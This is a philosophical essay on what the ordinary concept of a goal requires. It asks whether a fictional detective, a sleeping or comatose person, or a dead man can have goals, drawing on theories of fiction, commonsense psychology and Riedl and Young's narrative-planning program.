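# Can fictional characters and the dead have goals? What the ordinary concept of a goal requires

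## What do we say about someone when we say they have a goal?

A goal, in the everyday sense, is what someone or something is trying, or is set, to bring about. People routinely use the idea to explain and predict what others do. They might say that a woman took the night shift because she wants a promotion, or that a man is being nice because he's trying to sell his car. Philosophers and psychologists study goals under several headings (desire, intention, purpose), and they disagree about what a thing must be like to have a goal. Everyday usage doesn't settle the matter, because people talk about the goals of companies, cats, characters in novels and the dead in almost the same words.

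An *ascription* is a statement or thought that attributes a goal, or some other mental state, to something. The *bearer* is the thing that has the goal, if anything has it. The *content* is the state of affairs the goal is for, such as being famous.

### Ada, Orme and Zed

Ada is a detective who wants fame. She is invented, but she stands in for any real, living person. Orme is a detective in a novel who also wants fame. Before he died, Zed asked his family to cremate him. His funeral is on Friday.

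"Ada wants to be famous" and "Orme wants to be famous" have the same verb, tense and structure. So do "Ada is trying to get her name in the papers" and "Orme is trying to get his name in the papers". We usually use the past tense for Zed, but the present can also sound natural. His sister can say "no, Zed wants a cremation" while planning his funeral, and a cousin reading his letter of instructions can say "he's trying to save us money".

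"Is trying to" applies in so many cases partly because it commits the speaker to so little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out that "he is doing A" doesn't imply that he will succeed, or even get very far. Someone can be crossing the road when a car hits him at the first step. So a reader on page ten can already say what Orme is trying to do.

The shared grammar also makes it easy to confuse three questions: whether it is true that an individual has a goal, whether that individual exists now, and whether some state of that individual explains what it does. For Ada, the answer to all three is normally yes, since she wants fame, she exists, and she phoned a journalist because she wants fame. But if she phoned only because her boss told her to, her desire for fame doesn't explain the call, even though she still exists and has that desire.

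An examiner would mark "Orme wants fame" correct and "Orme wants a quiet life" incorrect, so there is some standard of correctness for claims about what Orme wants. It doesn't follow that Orme exists (philosophers of fiction disagree about whether characters exist and, if they do, what they are). It certainly doesn't follow that a state inside him produces his moves in chapter three, which a novelist wrote. "He wanted a cremation" is plainly true of Zed, but he is dead, and his family will be the ones acting on Friday. The debate about posthumous harm is about whether anything still counts as a harm or benefit to him.

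### Goals and their neighbours

Several other notions sit close to that of a goal, and "wants" can slide between them.

We can desire something without having it as a goal. *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001), a study of how ordinary speakers sort mental states, gives the example of someone who wants world peace but plans no steps towards it. Most people would call that a desire or a hope, but would hesitate to call it one of her goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), there is dispute over whether desires, goals and purposes are fundamentally one kind of mental state or several, so this distinction is about how we use the words and may not reflect a deep difference in the mind.

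An intention requires more than a goal. Malle and Knobe argue that people look for three features before they call a state an intention: its content is an action of the person who has it, it results from reasoning, and the person has committed herself to it. Their evidence is mostly about verbs. In a sample from a news database, what people "intended", "planned" or "decided" concerned themselves in 98% of cases, against 63% for what they "wanted", "wished" or "hoped". When Malle and Knobe gave 109 students the sentence "I am serious: I ___ to be back by midnight", 82% filled the gap with an intention verb, compared with 6% for "I ___ you to be back by midnight". Commitment also mattered a lot. For a woman who may move to Europe, 84% chose an intention verb if she had already given notice, 41% if the sentence said only "next year", and 15% if the move was a childhood dream for "some day".

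Malle and Knobe discuss the sentence "She bought a ticket with the intention of winning the jackpot." It is ordinary English, but she can't literally intend to win, because winning isn't something she does. Malle and Knobe side with the philosophers who say that the phrase refers to a goal or aim. Similarly, Ada can intend to phone the journalist, but her fame depends on other people. A goal, like a desire, can therefore be for something outside a person's control, but it influences action in a way that an idle desire doesn't.

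Malle and Knobe conclude that the ordinary concept of intention requires reasoning and that the ordinary concept of desire doesn't. Their data don't show what the concept of a goal requires, because "goal" was never among the words the students could choose. Malle and Knobe also warn that not all the students paid attention throughout the 40-minute mass questionnaire.

Functions are easier to tell apart from goals. A heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart isn't trying to do anything. Interests, in the sense of what is good for someone, are just as easy to distinguish from goals. A full night's sleep is in Ada's interest, but it isn't her goal when she spends the night on a stakeout. Some philosophers do try to explain interests in terms of desires. On the simplest desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, how well off a person is depends on how far her desires are satisfied. But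 Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, thinks the theory's defenders must say which desires count. He distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed for whatever reason to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Having a goal seems closer to the behavioural sense, so even this theory doesn't justify treating every goal as an interest.

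Finally, a goal differs from a mere outcome. Suppose a man earns his wage by pumping water into a house, learns that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping. He causes the poisoning and foresees it, and the encyclopedia's entry on intention even allows that he poisons the household intentionally. But the poisoning isn't his goal, and he would pump just the same if the water were clean.

### What would satisfy a goal

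To know someone's goal, we have to know its content more precisely than everyday speech usually states it. The encyclopedia's entry on desire gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She didn't say so, but her desire is presumably satisfied only if she drinks a cup in the near future, not if she owns one soon without drinking it or just drinks one someday. Ada's goal of fame is vaguer. The fame might have to come in her lifetime, or for her detective work, and being on every front page because of a scandal may not count.

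A goal is satisfied when its content comes about. Satisfaction in this sense is a relation between the goal's content and the world, not a feeling. Suppose Ada wants to be famous, and the newspapers make her famous on Tuesday morning while she sits in a parked van with no phone signal. Her goal is satisfied that morning, even if a lorry hits the van at noon and kills her before she finds out. The exception is a goal whose content includes knowing. If Ada wants to *enjoy* being famous, her goal can't be satisfied before she learns that she is.

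A person's goal can also be satisfied without their own effort bringing it about. Someone who intends to skip breakfast, and then skips it because she forgot about it, has done what she intended, though not by acting on the intention. Similarly, if Zed's family cremate him on Friday, what he asked for happens even though he doesn't know about it. That alone doesn't show that he still has the goal on Friday, or that satisfying it does him any good.

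### Ada asleep, and worse

Most of the time, people aren't thinking about most of their goals. Philosophers call a state *occurrent* when it is active now and *standing* when it persists while the person isn't thinking about it. The entry on desire gives the example of Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months and thinks about them now and then. We can ask what is left of Ada's goal as she becomes less and less active.

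While a woman who wants fame is on the phone to a journalist, her desire is occurrent. It guides what she says, and she may feel it. An hour later, when she is doing the dishes, she still wants fame, but the desire is now standing, meaning that she has it without it being active.

When Ada is in dreamless sleep, her thoughts and feelings are gone, and so, it is usually assumed, is all experience. She still has a disposition: if someone woke her with news of a reporter at the door, she would behave like someone who wants to be famous. "Ada wants fame" seems as true while she sleeps as when she is awake, or at least nobody hesitates to say it. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real, and that a so-called standing desire is merely a tendency to produce them. But standing desires seem to explain things. For example, Nora notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's counter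 because she already wanted to know what tea there was, before the tin made her think of it.

No reporter can wake her while she is under anaesthesia, and her disposition can't show itself until the drug wears off, but the drug has only blocked it. On a common theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about, and according to the encyclopedia's entry, a person who is asleep or drugged can still have that disposition. Her brain retains whatever will make her want fame again at six o'clock without anyone having to persuade her afresh.

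If she is in an irreversible coma, the answer depends on the damage. If the injury has destroyed the parts of the brain that stored her ambitions, her body is still alive, and her diaries and her friends' memories of her remain, but nothing in her could count as a standing state. People would be right to switch to "she wanted". Suppose instead that the injury has destroyed only what keeps a person awake. Then it may still be true that she would go after fame if somebody could wake her, though nobody ever will. One can call that a permanently blocked disposition, or one can say that a disposition nothing could ever trigger again no longer counts as one. The dispositional theory doesn't obviously favor either description, and "she wants" and "she wanted" both sound a little off.

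The earlier steps are less doubtful. If Ada has her goal in dreamless sleep, then having a goal at a given moment can't require reasoning about it or experiencing anything *at that moment*.

### Trying, succeeding and going in circles

The fullest attempt to write down what people take for granted about goals comes from artificial intelligence. Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, set out in first-order logic how people think they think, which need not be how they actually think. They never define "goal". They treat it as a relation between an agent and a possible state or event, and pin it down by axioms. The central one, somewhat simplified, is

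$$\text{goal}(e_2, a) \wedge \text{believe}(a, \text{cause}(e_1, e_2)) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(e_1, a)$$

If an agent has $e_2$ as a goal and believes that $e_1$ causes $e_2$, the agent will also have $e_1$ as a goal, called a *subgoal* of $e_2$. For example, Ada wants fame, believes that press coverage leads to fame, and so comes to want press coverage. The rule holds only by default, because an agent may choose another way to bring about $e_2$.

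Other notions can then be defined in terms of goals. To *try* for something is to carry out one of its subgoals, where having the subgoal causes the action. Suppose Pat wants to meet Chris and is driving to a shop where, unknown to him, Chris is. His driving will help bring about the meeting, but he isn't trying to meet Chris by driving there, because his goal of meeting Chris didn't cause him to drive there. Someone *succeeds* when their trying causes the result, and *fails* when they try and the result doesn't come about. Someone can also try and get the result for another reason. In Hobbs and Gordon's example, a student studies, scores zero on the final, and passes because the professor gives everyone an A in protest at something. Her goal is satisfied, but only by luck, so she hasn't succeeded. *Importance* depends on position in the agent's plan: what serves a goal matters less than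 the goal, and an event matters to the extent that it helps or thwarts one. Hobbs and Gordon put a single goal, thriving, at the top of the plan, mostly because this is formally convenient.

In this system, trying requires a belief about what leads to what, since a subgoal comes with such a belief, but having a goal doesn't. Something with a goal and no beliefs about causes wouldn't violate the central axiom, though it wouldn't acquire any subgoals. Hobbs and Gordon are also permissive about what can have a goal. They say General Motors has the goal of selling cars, and they even speak, in quotation marks, of a volcano's "goal" of erupting, by supposing a hypothetical agent who has that goal. A reader could apply the axioms to Orme just as well, because they describe what follows from having a goal without settling what sort of thing can have one.

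Hobbs and Gordon gloss having a goal as wanting. Requiring a bearer to want something doesn't help with hard cases, though, because anyone unsure whether Orme has a goal will be just as unsure whether he wants anything. Marvin Minsky, in *Common Sense*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, complains that anyone who defines a goal as what one wants to achieve has to explain wanting by motive, desire, purpose or aim, and is soon back at the start. Such circular definitions are still useful, since one can learn a lot about a word from related words.

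Minsky proposes that something will seem to have a goal if its machinery contains a description of a future situation, has methods for reducing the difference between that situation and the present one, and keeps applying them. The description is essential. In *Intentions*, a section of his earlier *The Society of Mind*, he compares a rolling ball with a process that keeps stacking blocks, and says that persistence alone gives neither of them a goal. An imaginary critic in the draft chapter objects that this doesn't account for the joy of success or the distress of failure. Minsky agrees but replies that his account still captures more of the everyday concept than any other he has seen.

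The concept of a goal might include one or both of two further requirements. The first is that a thing must be capable of *means-end reasoning*, which is choosing an act because it thinks the act will lead to an outcome it wants. The second is that it must be capable of *experience*, which means there can be something it is like to be in its states. The philosopher Galen Strawson holds that desiring anything requires consciousness. Both requirements must be about capacities rather than what a thing is doing at the moment, because Ada still has her goal while she sleeps.

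## Does "the detective wants fame" attribute a goal to anything?

Whether a goal requires reasoning or experience matters for Orme only if something in his case could have a goal. Suppose that in the novel Orme pastes every newspaper report about himself into a scrapbook, and in chapter three he finds a body and phones a journalist before the police. The novelist never writes "Orme wanted fame", but anyone who has followed the plot would say that he wants it.

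"Orme wants fame" sounds true, but Orme doesn't exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* (2018), most laypeople would deny that characters exist, though they might add that characters do exist in another sense. *Fictional realists* think there are such things as fictional characters and *antirealists* deny this, but both have to explain why "Orme wants fame" sounds true.

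### "In the novel, Orme wants fame"

The simplest suggestion is that "the detective wants fame" is short for "in the novel, the detective wants fame". The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed that talk about characters often carries a prefix, "in such-and-such fiction", which speakers may leave out. An examiner marks "Orme wants fame" correct because everyone understands the missing "in the novel".

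It remains to say when the longer sentence is true. We can't just check whether the words are on the page, because narrators sometimes lie, and because much of what is true in a story appears nowhere in the text. Holmes has a liver, though Conan Doyle never mentions it. Lewis's answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Let $K_F$ be the set of worlds where someone tells the story $F$ as known fact, and let $w <_@ v$ mean that $w$ differs less from our actual world than $v$ does. Then "In $F$, $\varphi$" is true when

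$$\exists w \in K_F\,\big[\varphi \text{ holds at } w \;\wedge\; \forall v \in K_F\,(\varphi \text{ fails at } v \Rightarrow w <_@ v)\big]$$

To apply this to Orme, we start with the worlds where someone tells the whole novel as known fact. In all of them, a real detective called Orme keeps a scrapbook and phones the journalist first. In some he does so because he wants fame, and in others because of a bet or because a hypnotist told him to. In our world, people who collect their own press cuttings and call reporters to crime scenes usually want attention, and very few are under hypnosis. The worlds with hypnotists and strange bets therefore differ more from ours, so "In the novel, Orme wants fame" counts as true.

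The words "as known fact" deal with coincidences. A real detective called Orme, unknown to the novelist, might have done everything in the book, but he still wouldn't be the Orme of the novel. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, credits this worry to Saul Kripke. He answers that the story's account of the detective's deeds might come true by accident, but its account of its own origin couldn't.

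Lewis also offered a version that measures closeness from the beliefs everyone openly shared in the author's community, instead of from the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives a reason to prefer it. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, the version that starts from the facts makes this true in the Holmes stories as well. The choice of version also affects what characters want. Suppose most people who court the press really want a dead father's approval, but nobody knew this in the novelist's day. Then Orme probably wants his father's approval too if we go by the facts, but he just wants fame if we go by shared belief. Lewis allowed that critics who find an Oedipus complex in Hamlet may be relying on the facts. Shared belief also has odd results, such as that God exists in every Victorian novel that leaves the question open.

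On either version, nothing in the actual world has Orme's goal. Some men in the other worlds want fame, and Lewis thought those worlds were as real as ours, but we can use his analysis while treating the worlds as abstract objects.

Savage, in *The Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, objects that the prefix can't explain some of the ways speakers use these sentences. In one imagined conversation, Sam says that Holmes couldn't have been a great detective while taking so much cocaine. Adam replies that in the stories he was. Sam accepts this but keeps arguing, and suggests that Watson may have solved the cases while Holmes took the credit. If Sam had only been talking about what is true in the stories, Adam's reply would have settled the matter. Readers could argue about Orme in the same way. Savage also cites a survey by Piccinini and Scott in which over 80% of informed speakers judged sentences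 of this kind about Santa Claus and Mickey Mouse to be true.

A defender of the prefix can reply that Sam has begun a new story and is now talking about what is true in that one. Savage considers how defenders might respond and isn't convinced. The survey result fits both views, because people who silently supply the prefix would also answer "true". In any case, Savage doesn't identify anything that has the goal. Savage thinks the sentence is true as it stands, and gives up the rule that such a sentence is true only if its name refers to something with the right property. So "Orme wants fame" could be literally true without attributing a goal to anything.

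The name "Orme" raises a more technical problem for the prefix view. On a popular theory, a name contributes only the thing it refers to. If "Orme" refers to nothing, the prefix is attached to a sentence that is missing a part, and as Franck Lihoreau puts it in his introduction to a collection on fiction and truth, the stories don't attribute cleverness to nothingness. One solution is to treat the name as short for a description. Lihoreau reports another, from Brendan Murday, on which the prefix works like an instruction to go to the world of the novel, treat it as the actual one, find whoever "Orme" refers to there, and check whether he wants fame.

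### Readers who play along

Kendall Walton thinks that a novel is a *prop* in a game of make-believe. When children playing in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears, the stumps are props, and whoever comes across one is supposed to imagine a bear. Similarly, Walton thinks something is true in a novel if readers are supposed to imagine it. "Orme wants fame" is then a correct move in the game, because readers are supposed to imagine that Orme wants fame.

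Walton doesn't need to add a prefix to the sentence, which helps when a character narrates. Proust's narrator begins, "For a long time I used to go to bed early." If you say that sentence with "according to *In Search of Lost Time*" in front of it, you make a claim about your own bedtime. Similarly, if Orme told his own story, "according to the novel, I want fame" would attribute the desire for fame to the speaker instead of Orme.

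On this account, nothing has the goal. The only people involved are the readers, who are supposed to imagine something, which isn't the same as wanting fame.

The pretense account has trouble when people talk about fiction without playing along with any particular story. A critic who says that fame-hungry detectives became more common in novels after 1950 doesn't seem to be pretending anything, and no novelist wrote that sentence into a novel. Walton replies that such talk belongs to unofficial games with looser rules. On his view, when we say that Mickey Mouse is a pop culture icon, we pretend that there are characters who can be icons, and facts about actual popular culture determine what it is right to say. One can probably invent a game for any given sentence, but it's harder to show that a critic's inferences from one sentence to the next remain valid when the sentences are read this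 way.

### A created thing that wants nothing

Peter van Inwagen based an argument for realism on those inferences. Suppose there is a character who, for every novel, either appears in it or is the model for a character who does. It follows that if no character appears in every novel, then some character is modelled on another. This inference is obviously valid if "there is a character" means what it seems to mean, but it may not be valid if each sentence is really about some game of make-believe.

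Realists such as van Inwagen, Kripke and Amie Thomasson conclude that characters exist as abstract objects. On Thomasson's account, Orme is an artefact that couldn't have come into being without the novelist and lasts only as long as some work featuring it does. Some realists compare characters to marriages, which exist because people have certain practices. The novelist really did create the character Orme, which may be forty years old. But it isn't a detective, because only a physical thing could be one, and it doesn't want fame either, though the novelist *ascribed* that property to it.

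The realist therefore paraphrases the sentence as "according to the novel, the character Orme wants fame". Here "Orme" refers to something that exists, but that thing has no goal. One objection in the encyclopedia is that this paraphrase leaves out the sense in which characters really are as their stories describe them. A realist can answer that an examiner only needs to know what the novelist ascribed to Orme.

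Anthony Everett attacked realism with stories about identity. Suppose a stranger in the novel writes to the papers praising Orme, and the novelist deliberately leaves open whether the stranger is Orme himself. If characters exist, there seems to be no fact about whether Orme and the stranger are one thing or two. A novelist might even write that they are the same man and also that they are different men. Voltolini, in *Against Against Fictional Realism*, summarises the charge as being that fictional entities would violate basic laws of logic.

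Murday, in *Fictional Realism and Indeterminate Identity*, replies that such a story has two salient fragments, which realists can treat separately. Ross Cameron and Richard Woodward say that the two characters are identical in one sense and distinct in another. Yum rejects this approach in *Against the Precisificational Approach to Fictional Inconsistencies*. A different objection is that van Inwagen's way of arguing proves too much. "That little green man is just a trick of the light" can be true, but few would conclude that there is a little green man who has the property of being a trick of the light.

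If Everett is right, there is no abstract Orme. If he's wrong, there is one, and it doesn't want anything.

### Two ways of having a property

Edward Zalta also thinks that Orme is an abstract object, but he lets us say that Orme has the property of wanting fame. In his view, things can have properties in two ways. Ada *exemplifies* wanting fame, which is the ordinary way to have a property. Orme *encodes* it, because he wants fame in the novel. Orme also exemplifies some properties, such as being a fictional character. The encyclopedia compares such an object to the subject of "The US President faces an election every four years", which is the office rather than any particular president.

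This makes "Orme wants fame" true of something without a prefix. But the office of president doesn't worry about elections, and encoding a goal doesn't involve trying to do anything. If having a goal means being set to bring something about, then an abstract object doesn't have a goal just by encoding one.

Critics may also complain that Zalta never defines "encodes", so we learn little when he tells us that Orme encodes a goal. He treats the notion as basic and defends it by what he can prove with it, including that abstract objects exist. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of abstract objects, but it gives us no reason to think that encoding a goal is a way of pursuing it.

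### A detective who doesn't exist, and one who might have

Terence Parsons, who revived ideas of the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, took the sentence at face value. In his view some objects don't exist, and Orme is one of them. The ordinary properties that characterise an object, such as being a detective, are its *nuclear* properties. For any class $C$ of them there is an object with exactly those properties:

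$$\forall C\,\exists o\,\forall P\,(o \text{ has } P \leftrightarrow P \in C)$$

Here $P$ ranges over nuclear properties. The formula implies that some object has all the nuclear properties that the novel gives Orme. That object wants fame in the same sense as Ada does, so Parsons can say that the sentence attributes a goal to something that doesn't exist.

Bertrand Russell had already raised a problem for Meinong. Orme exists in the novel, so if the object has all the properties that he has in the novel, it exists after all. Parsons answers that real existence isn't a nuclear property, and that the object gets at most a "watered-down" version of it from the story. Fame seems to need the same treatment. Suppose Orme dies unknown in the last chapter, but the novel sells forty million copies and everyone has now heard of him. For Thomasson, the thing that became famous never wanted fame. But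 Parsons has one object that wanted fame and is famous. Unless he distinguishes the fame it wanted from the fame it got, its goal seems to have been satisfied, which no reader of the last chapter would accept.

The most serious objection concerns the novelist. We ordinarily think that she created Orme, but Parsons's objects were there all along, so she would have had to pick out the right one. Chakravarty (2021), in *Fictional characters and their discontents*, sets out this "selection problem", which he takes from R. M. Sainsbury. If the finished novel determines the object's properties, it's unclear how she could have been writing about that object in chapter one, before she had decided on most of them. Hector-Neri Castañeda replied that storytellers put such objects together, but that is close to saying that they create them.

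*Possibilists* hold that Orme is a merely possible man. He doesn't exist in the actual world, but in some other world he exists and wants fame. Kripke asked which possible man he would be. Many possible detectives, with different parents and childhoods, fit the novel equally well, and nothing seems to single one out. Lewis replied that all of them count as Orme, because each is, in his own world, the man readers learn about under the name "Orme". Graham Priest replied that an author can think of one nonexistent individual even if others are indistinguishable from him.

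Neither reply helps much with goals, because the fact that something could have wanted fame doesn't mean it does. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about admiration. In some possible worlds Stalin devotes his life to rescuing migrants at sea, but this doesn't make him at all admirable. Likewise, Ada could have wanted to be a nun, but that isn't one of her goals. "Orme wants fame more than Ada does" also seems to be about how much he wants it, not how much he could have wanted it.

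| Account | What "Orme wants fame" amounts to | What has the goal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | In the novel, Orme wants fame | Nothing actual | People also argue about characters apart from the stories |
| Make-believe | Readers are to imagine that Orme wants fame | Nothing | Critics don't seem to be pretending |
| Created abstract thing | The novelist ascribed wanting fame to the character Orme | Nothing, though the character exists | Stories with unclear or contradictory identities |
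| Encoding | An abstract object encodes wanting fame | An abstract object, but only by encoding | Encoding a goal involves no trying |
| Nonexistent object | A nonexistent detective wants fame | Something that doesn't exist | How the novelist picks it out |
| Merely possible person | In some other world, Orme wants fame | Someone who isn't actual | Which possible person he is |

According to all of these accounts, nothing in the actual world has the goal in the way that Ada has hers. We can therefore ask how Orme differs from Ada without settling the dispute about fictional characters. Three tests show the differences.

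### What the novelist left out

Suppose the novelist never raises the question of whether Orme prefers fame to money. On the prefix view, he would take a bribe to stay out of the papers in some worlds and refuse it in others equally close to ours. So it isn't true in the novel that he prefers fame or that he prefers money, only that he prefers one of them or is indifferent. For Walton, readers needn't imagine any particular preference, and for Thomasson, the novelist didn't ascribe one.

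Parsons and Zalta have to say that the fictional object itself is incomplete. The encyclopedia uses Holmes's hands as its example. If Doyle never says whether Holmes is right-handed, left-handed or ambidextrous, then Holmes is none of these, though he does have the property of being one of them. On Parsons's view, the detective therefore wants fame just as Ada does, but has some preference between fame and money without having a particular one. Possible men are not incomplete in this way. Some of them would take the money and some wouldn't, and the open question is then which of them is Orme.

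Readers can fill some gaps from general knowledge. *Fictional truth* defends what Walton called the Reality Principle, the rule that a story contains whatever would have been the case if its basic events had happened. By that rule, Orme wants to go on breathing. But the rule doesn't explain how readers know that zombies in an otherwise typical zombie story stumble and don't run. They know this from other zombie stories, not from thinking about what real corpses would do. It is also hard to see how any general rule could settle whether Orme would take the bribe.

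Ada may never have compared fame with money either, and perhaps nothing about her yet determines which she prefers. But someone can offer her the money, and her answer would be evidence about her, even if the offer partly shaped the preference. Nobody can make Orme an offer. If a sequel has him take the bribe, the novelist has added a preference rather than discovered one he already had.

### When chapters disagree

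Suppose the novelist writes in chapter two that Orme has wanted fame since he was a boy, then forgets this and writes in chapter nine that he has never wanted it. These statements contradict each other, rather than describing conflicting desires. Ada can want fame and also want to be left alone, but she can't both want fame and not want it in the same sense and at the same time.

Conan Doyle made a slip of this kind when he put Watson's single war wound sometimes in the shoulder and sometimes in the leg. Lewis handles such cases by breaking the story into consistent fragments and seeing what is true in each. He first counted something as true in the story only if it was true in every fragment. By that method, it isn't true in the novel that Orme wants fame, nor that he doesn't. Lewis later preferred to count whatever is true in at least one fragment, because the stricter method discards things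 the author explicitly wrote. By the later method, it is true in the novel that Orme wants fame, and also true that he doesn't, but it isn't true that he both does and doesn't.

Ada is different, because if two statements about her are true, their conjunction is also true. Lewis has to give up that rule for inconsistent fiction, since otherwise a careless novelist could make a contradiction true in her novel.

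Thomasson can explain the slip by saying that the novelist ascribed incompatible properties to one character, and there is no contradiction in a novelist's doing that. Zalta's object can encode both properties without exemplifying either. Possibilists have more difficulty, because no possible man fits the whole text. Priest brings in impossible worlds for such stories. Parsons later argued that when different Holmes stories conflict over whether Holmes is bald, there is one Holmes and no answer to whether he is bald. Presumably there would also be no answer to whether Orme wants fame.

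Some clashes come from a character's lies rather than from slips. If Orme narrates the novel and keeps insisting that he doesn't care about fame while he pastes in the next cutting, readers will conclude that he wants it and is lying, perhaps to himself. Lewis discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts that he is the best at everything, though in that fiction he is lying. Ada might lie about herself too, so this kind of clash doesn't separate her from Orme. A clash separates them only when the text is simply inconsistent, with no lie, change of heart or mistaken witness to explain it.

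### What explains the words on the page

In a literature class, "Because he wants fame" is a good answer to why Orme phoned the journalist first. "Because the novelist needed the journalist at the scene by chapter four" might also be true, but it explains why the novelist had him make the call. Orme's desire explains his phone call only within the novel. Outside the novel there is just a sentence describing a call, and Orme's desire doesn't explain why that sentence is there.

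There is no such split with Ada, because her desire helps to cause her call. We can also say that Orme wouldn't have called if he hadn't wanted fame, but this is only a claim about what happens in the novel. Poole (2018), following Voltolini, lists seven intuitions that a good theory of fictional entities should preserve, one of which is that such entities cause nothing. The accounts above fit this intuition well, since an abstract object can't move a pen, and neither can a man who doesn't exist or who lives in some other possible world.

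On one view, the character does help to cause the text. After attacking realism, Everett argued, together with Timothy Schroeder, that characters are ideas, made up of mental representations. Chakravarty likes this view partly because ideas, unlike abstract objects, can be causes and effects. The novelist's idea of Orme plausibly does affect what she writes. But an idea of a man who wants fame doesn't itself want fame, just as an idea of a fire doesn't burn anything. Chakravarty says a key challenge for the view is to explain how an idea could have a property such as being a detective, and his own proposal borrows the notion of encoding. So a character could pass the causal test and still have no goal. Any effect the novelist's idea has on the text is alongside that of her own goals, which are a separate matter.

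### Napoleon in *War and Peace*

Orme doesn't exist and has no goal, but a real person who appears in a novel can exist and still lack a goal the novel gives him. Napoleon, who appears in Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, existed and had goals while he was alive. Suppose Tolstoy has him wish, one morning, to impress a particular captured officer, and the real Napoleon never had that wish. Then "In *War and Peace*, Napoleon wanted to impress the officer" is true, while "Napoleon wanted to impress the officer" is false, because the name refers to someone who could have had the goal but didn't.

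Some philosophers think that the Napoleon of *War and Peace* is a fictional entity distinct from the emperor. If they're right, the invented wish is no different from Orme's desire for fame, but it's harder to explain why we can criticise a historical novelist for getting Napoleon wrong. The more common view is that Tolstoy was writing about the emperor himself, and that readers are meant to imagine things about him that may or may not have happened.

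The tests also give mixed results for Napoleon. If Tolstoy never mentions whether Napoleon wanted a son, readers can look at the historical record, and Stacie Friend would count what they find as true in the novel, because she assumes that whatever is really true is also true in a work of fiction unless the work excludes it. Tolstoy can contradict the record without making the novel inconsistent, because the record isn't part of the text. Napoleon's real ambitions help explain the words on the page, since without them Tolstoy would have had no invasion of Russia to write about, but they don't explain a wish that Tolstoy invents for him.

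Tolstoy might even have been right about the officer by accident. Napoleon would then have had the goal in reality as well as in the novel, but Tolstoy would have made it true only in the novel by writing it.

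## If the character has no goals, whose goals shape what it does?

Suppose a reader stops reading the novel at the end of chapter three, just after Orme phones the journalist, and correctly guesses that Orme will get himself into the photograph in chapter four. She guessed this by attributing a goal to him, although nothing in the actual world has that goal. It would be odd if guesses like this came true by luck.

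They come true because the novelist thinks about Orme in much the same way. She has a *model* of a person who wants fame, meaning something in her head that lets her work out what such a person would do, and she uses it to decide what Orme does next. The reader has a similar model, so her prediction about Orme is in effect a prediction about what the novelist will write. The prediction may fail if the novelist stops using the model, for example because she needs Orme in Lisbon by page 200 and doesn't much care how he gets there. The reader can also make good predictions that have nothing to do with what Orme wants, such as that he probably won't die in chapter four because there are three hundred pages left.

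The novelist has her own goals for the book and also represents Orme as having goals. The two sets of goals are hard to separate in a human writer, but one computer program stores them in different places.

### A program with an author's goal and characters' goals

*Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) describes a program that makes up plots. A human user supplies the *author goal*, which is a description of how the story must end. *Character goals* are the goals readers will take the characters to be pursuing.

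Riedl and Young built the program because ordinary planning programs write bad stories. Such a program takes a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a desired outcome, and searches for a series of actions that leads to the outcome. If the story has to end with the king dead and the princess locked in a tower, one valid plan is for the princess to kill the king and then lock herself in the tower. The program doesn't check whether she has a reason to do either.

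Riedl and Young's planner has to find a reason for what each character does. It groups actions into *frames of commitment*. A frame consists of one character, one goal, and the actions by which that character pursues the goal, the last of which achieves it. Something earlier in the story, or in the starting situation, must give the character the goal. Accidents, forces of nature and involuntary reactions, which Riedl and Young call happenings, need no reason. If $S$ is the set of actions in the story and $C$ is the set of frames, a finished story has to satisfy

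$$\forall s \in S\,\big(s \text{ is a happening} \;\vee\; \exists c \in C\,(s \text{ is part of } c)\big)$$

as well as the usual requirement that each action be possible at the point where it occurs.

One of their examples has the author goal that the President of the United States becomes corrupt. The program works backwards from there:

1. It looks for an action that would make the President corrupt, and finds that a villain could bribe him.
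2. The villain needs a reason. A bribe has several effects, one of which is that the villain controls the President, and the program picks this as the villain's goal. The starting situation already allows for his wanting it.
3. The villain needs money for the bribe, and a hero could give it to him. The hero needs a reason too, so the program gives him the goal that the villain should have the money, and explains this strange goal by having the villain coerce him.
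4. The coercion also needs a reason, which the program finds in the villain's plan to control the President.

The program put the bribe in the plan before the villain had any goal, because the user asked for a corrupt President. It found the villain's reason afterwards by searching the bribe's effects, though anyone who read the finished story would say that he offered the bribe because he wanted control. The program added the coercion only to explain the hero's gift. So representing characters as having goals changes what happens in the story, even though the villain's "goal" is just an entry in a data structure.

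By Minsky's standard, the whole program is the best candidate for having a goal here, since it contains a description of an outcome and keeps working towards that outcome. But it is set to produce a story about a corrupt President, not an actual corrupt President.

Other programs start from the characters. Riedl and Young mention Tale-Spin, a 1976 program that works out moment by moment what each character should do, and sometimes produces very short, oddly structured stories. Novelists presumably work in both ways. Orme's novelist might ask what a man like him would do on finding a body, and decide that he'd phone a journalist. Or she might need the journalist at the scene and look for a reason for Orme to phone him. In either case, readers can predict what Orme will do from his desire for fame, as long as she throws out actions that don't fit it.

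Riedl and Young tested whether their planner's stories made characters' intentions easier to follow. They gave it and a conventional planner the same cast, loosely based on *Aladdin*, and the same ending, in which Jafar marries Jasmine and the genie is dead. In the conventional planner's story, Aladdin fetches the magic lamp and later kills the genie, with no reason given for either act. In their planner's story, Jafar orders him to fetch the lamp, and he kills the genie because it frightens him.

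Thirty-two computer science students each read one of the stories and rated possible answers to "why" questions on a scale from 1 to 4. An existing psychological model of how people answer questions about stories had already classified the answers as good or poor. Students who read the new planner's story gave the good answers an average of 3.20, compared with 2.99 for the conventional story (p < 0.0585, just missing the usual 0.05 threshold). They gave the poor answers an average of 1.19, compared with 1.30 (p < 0.05).

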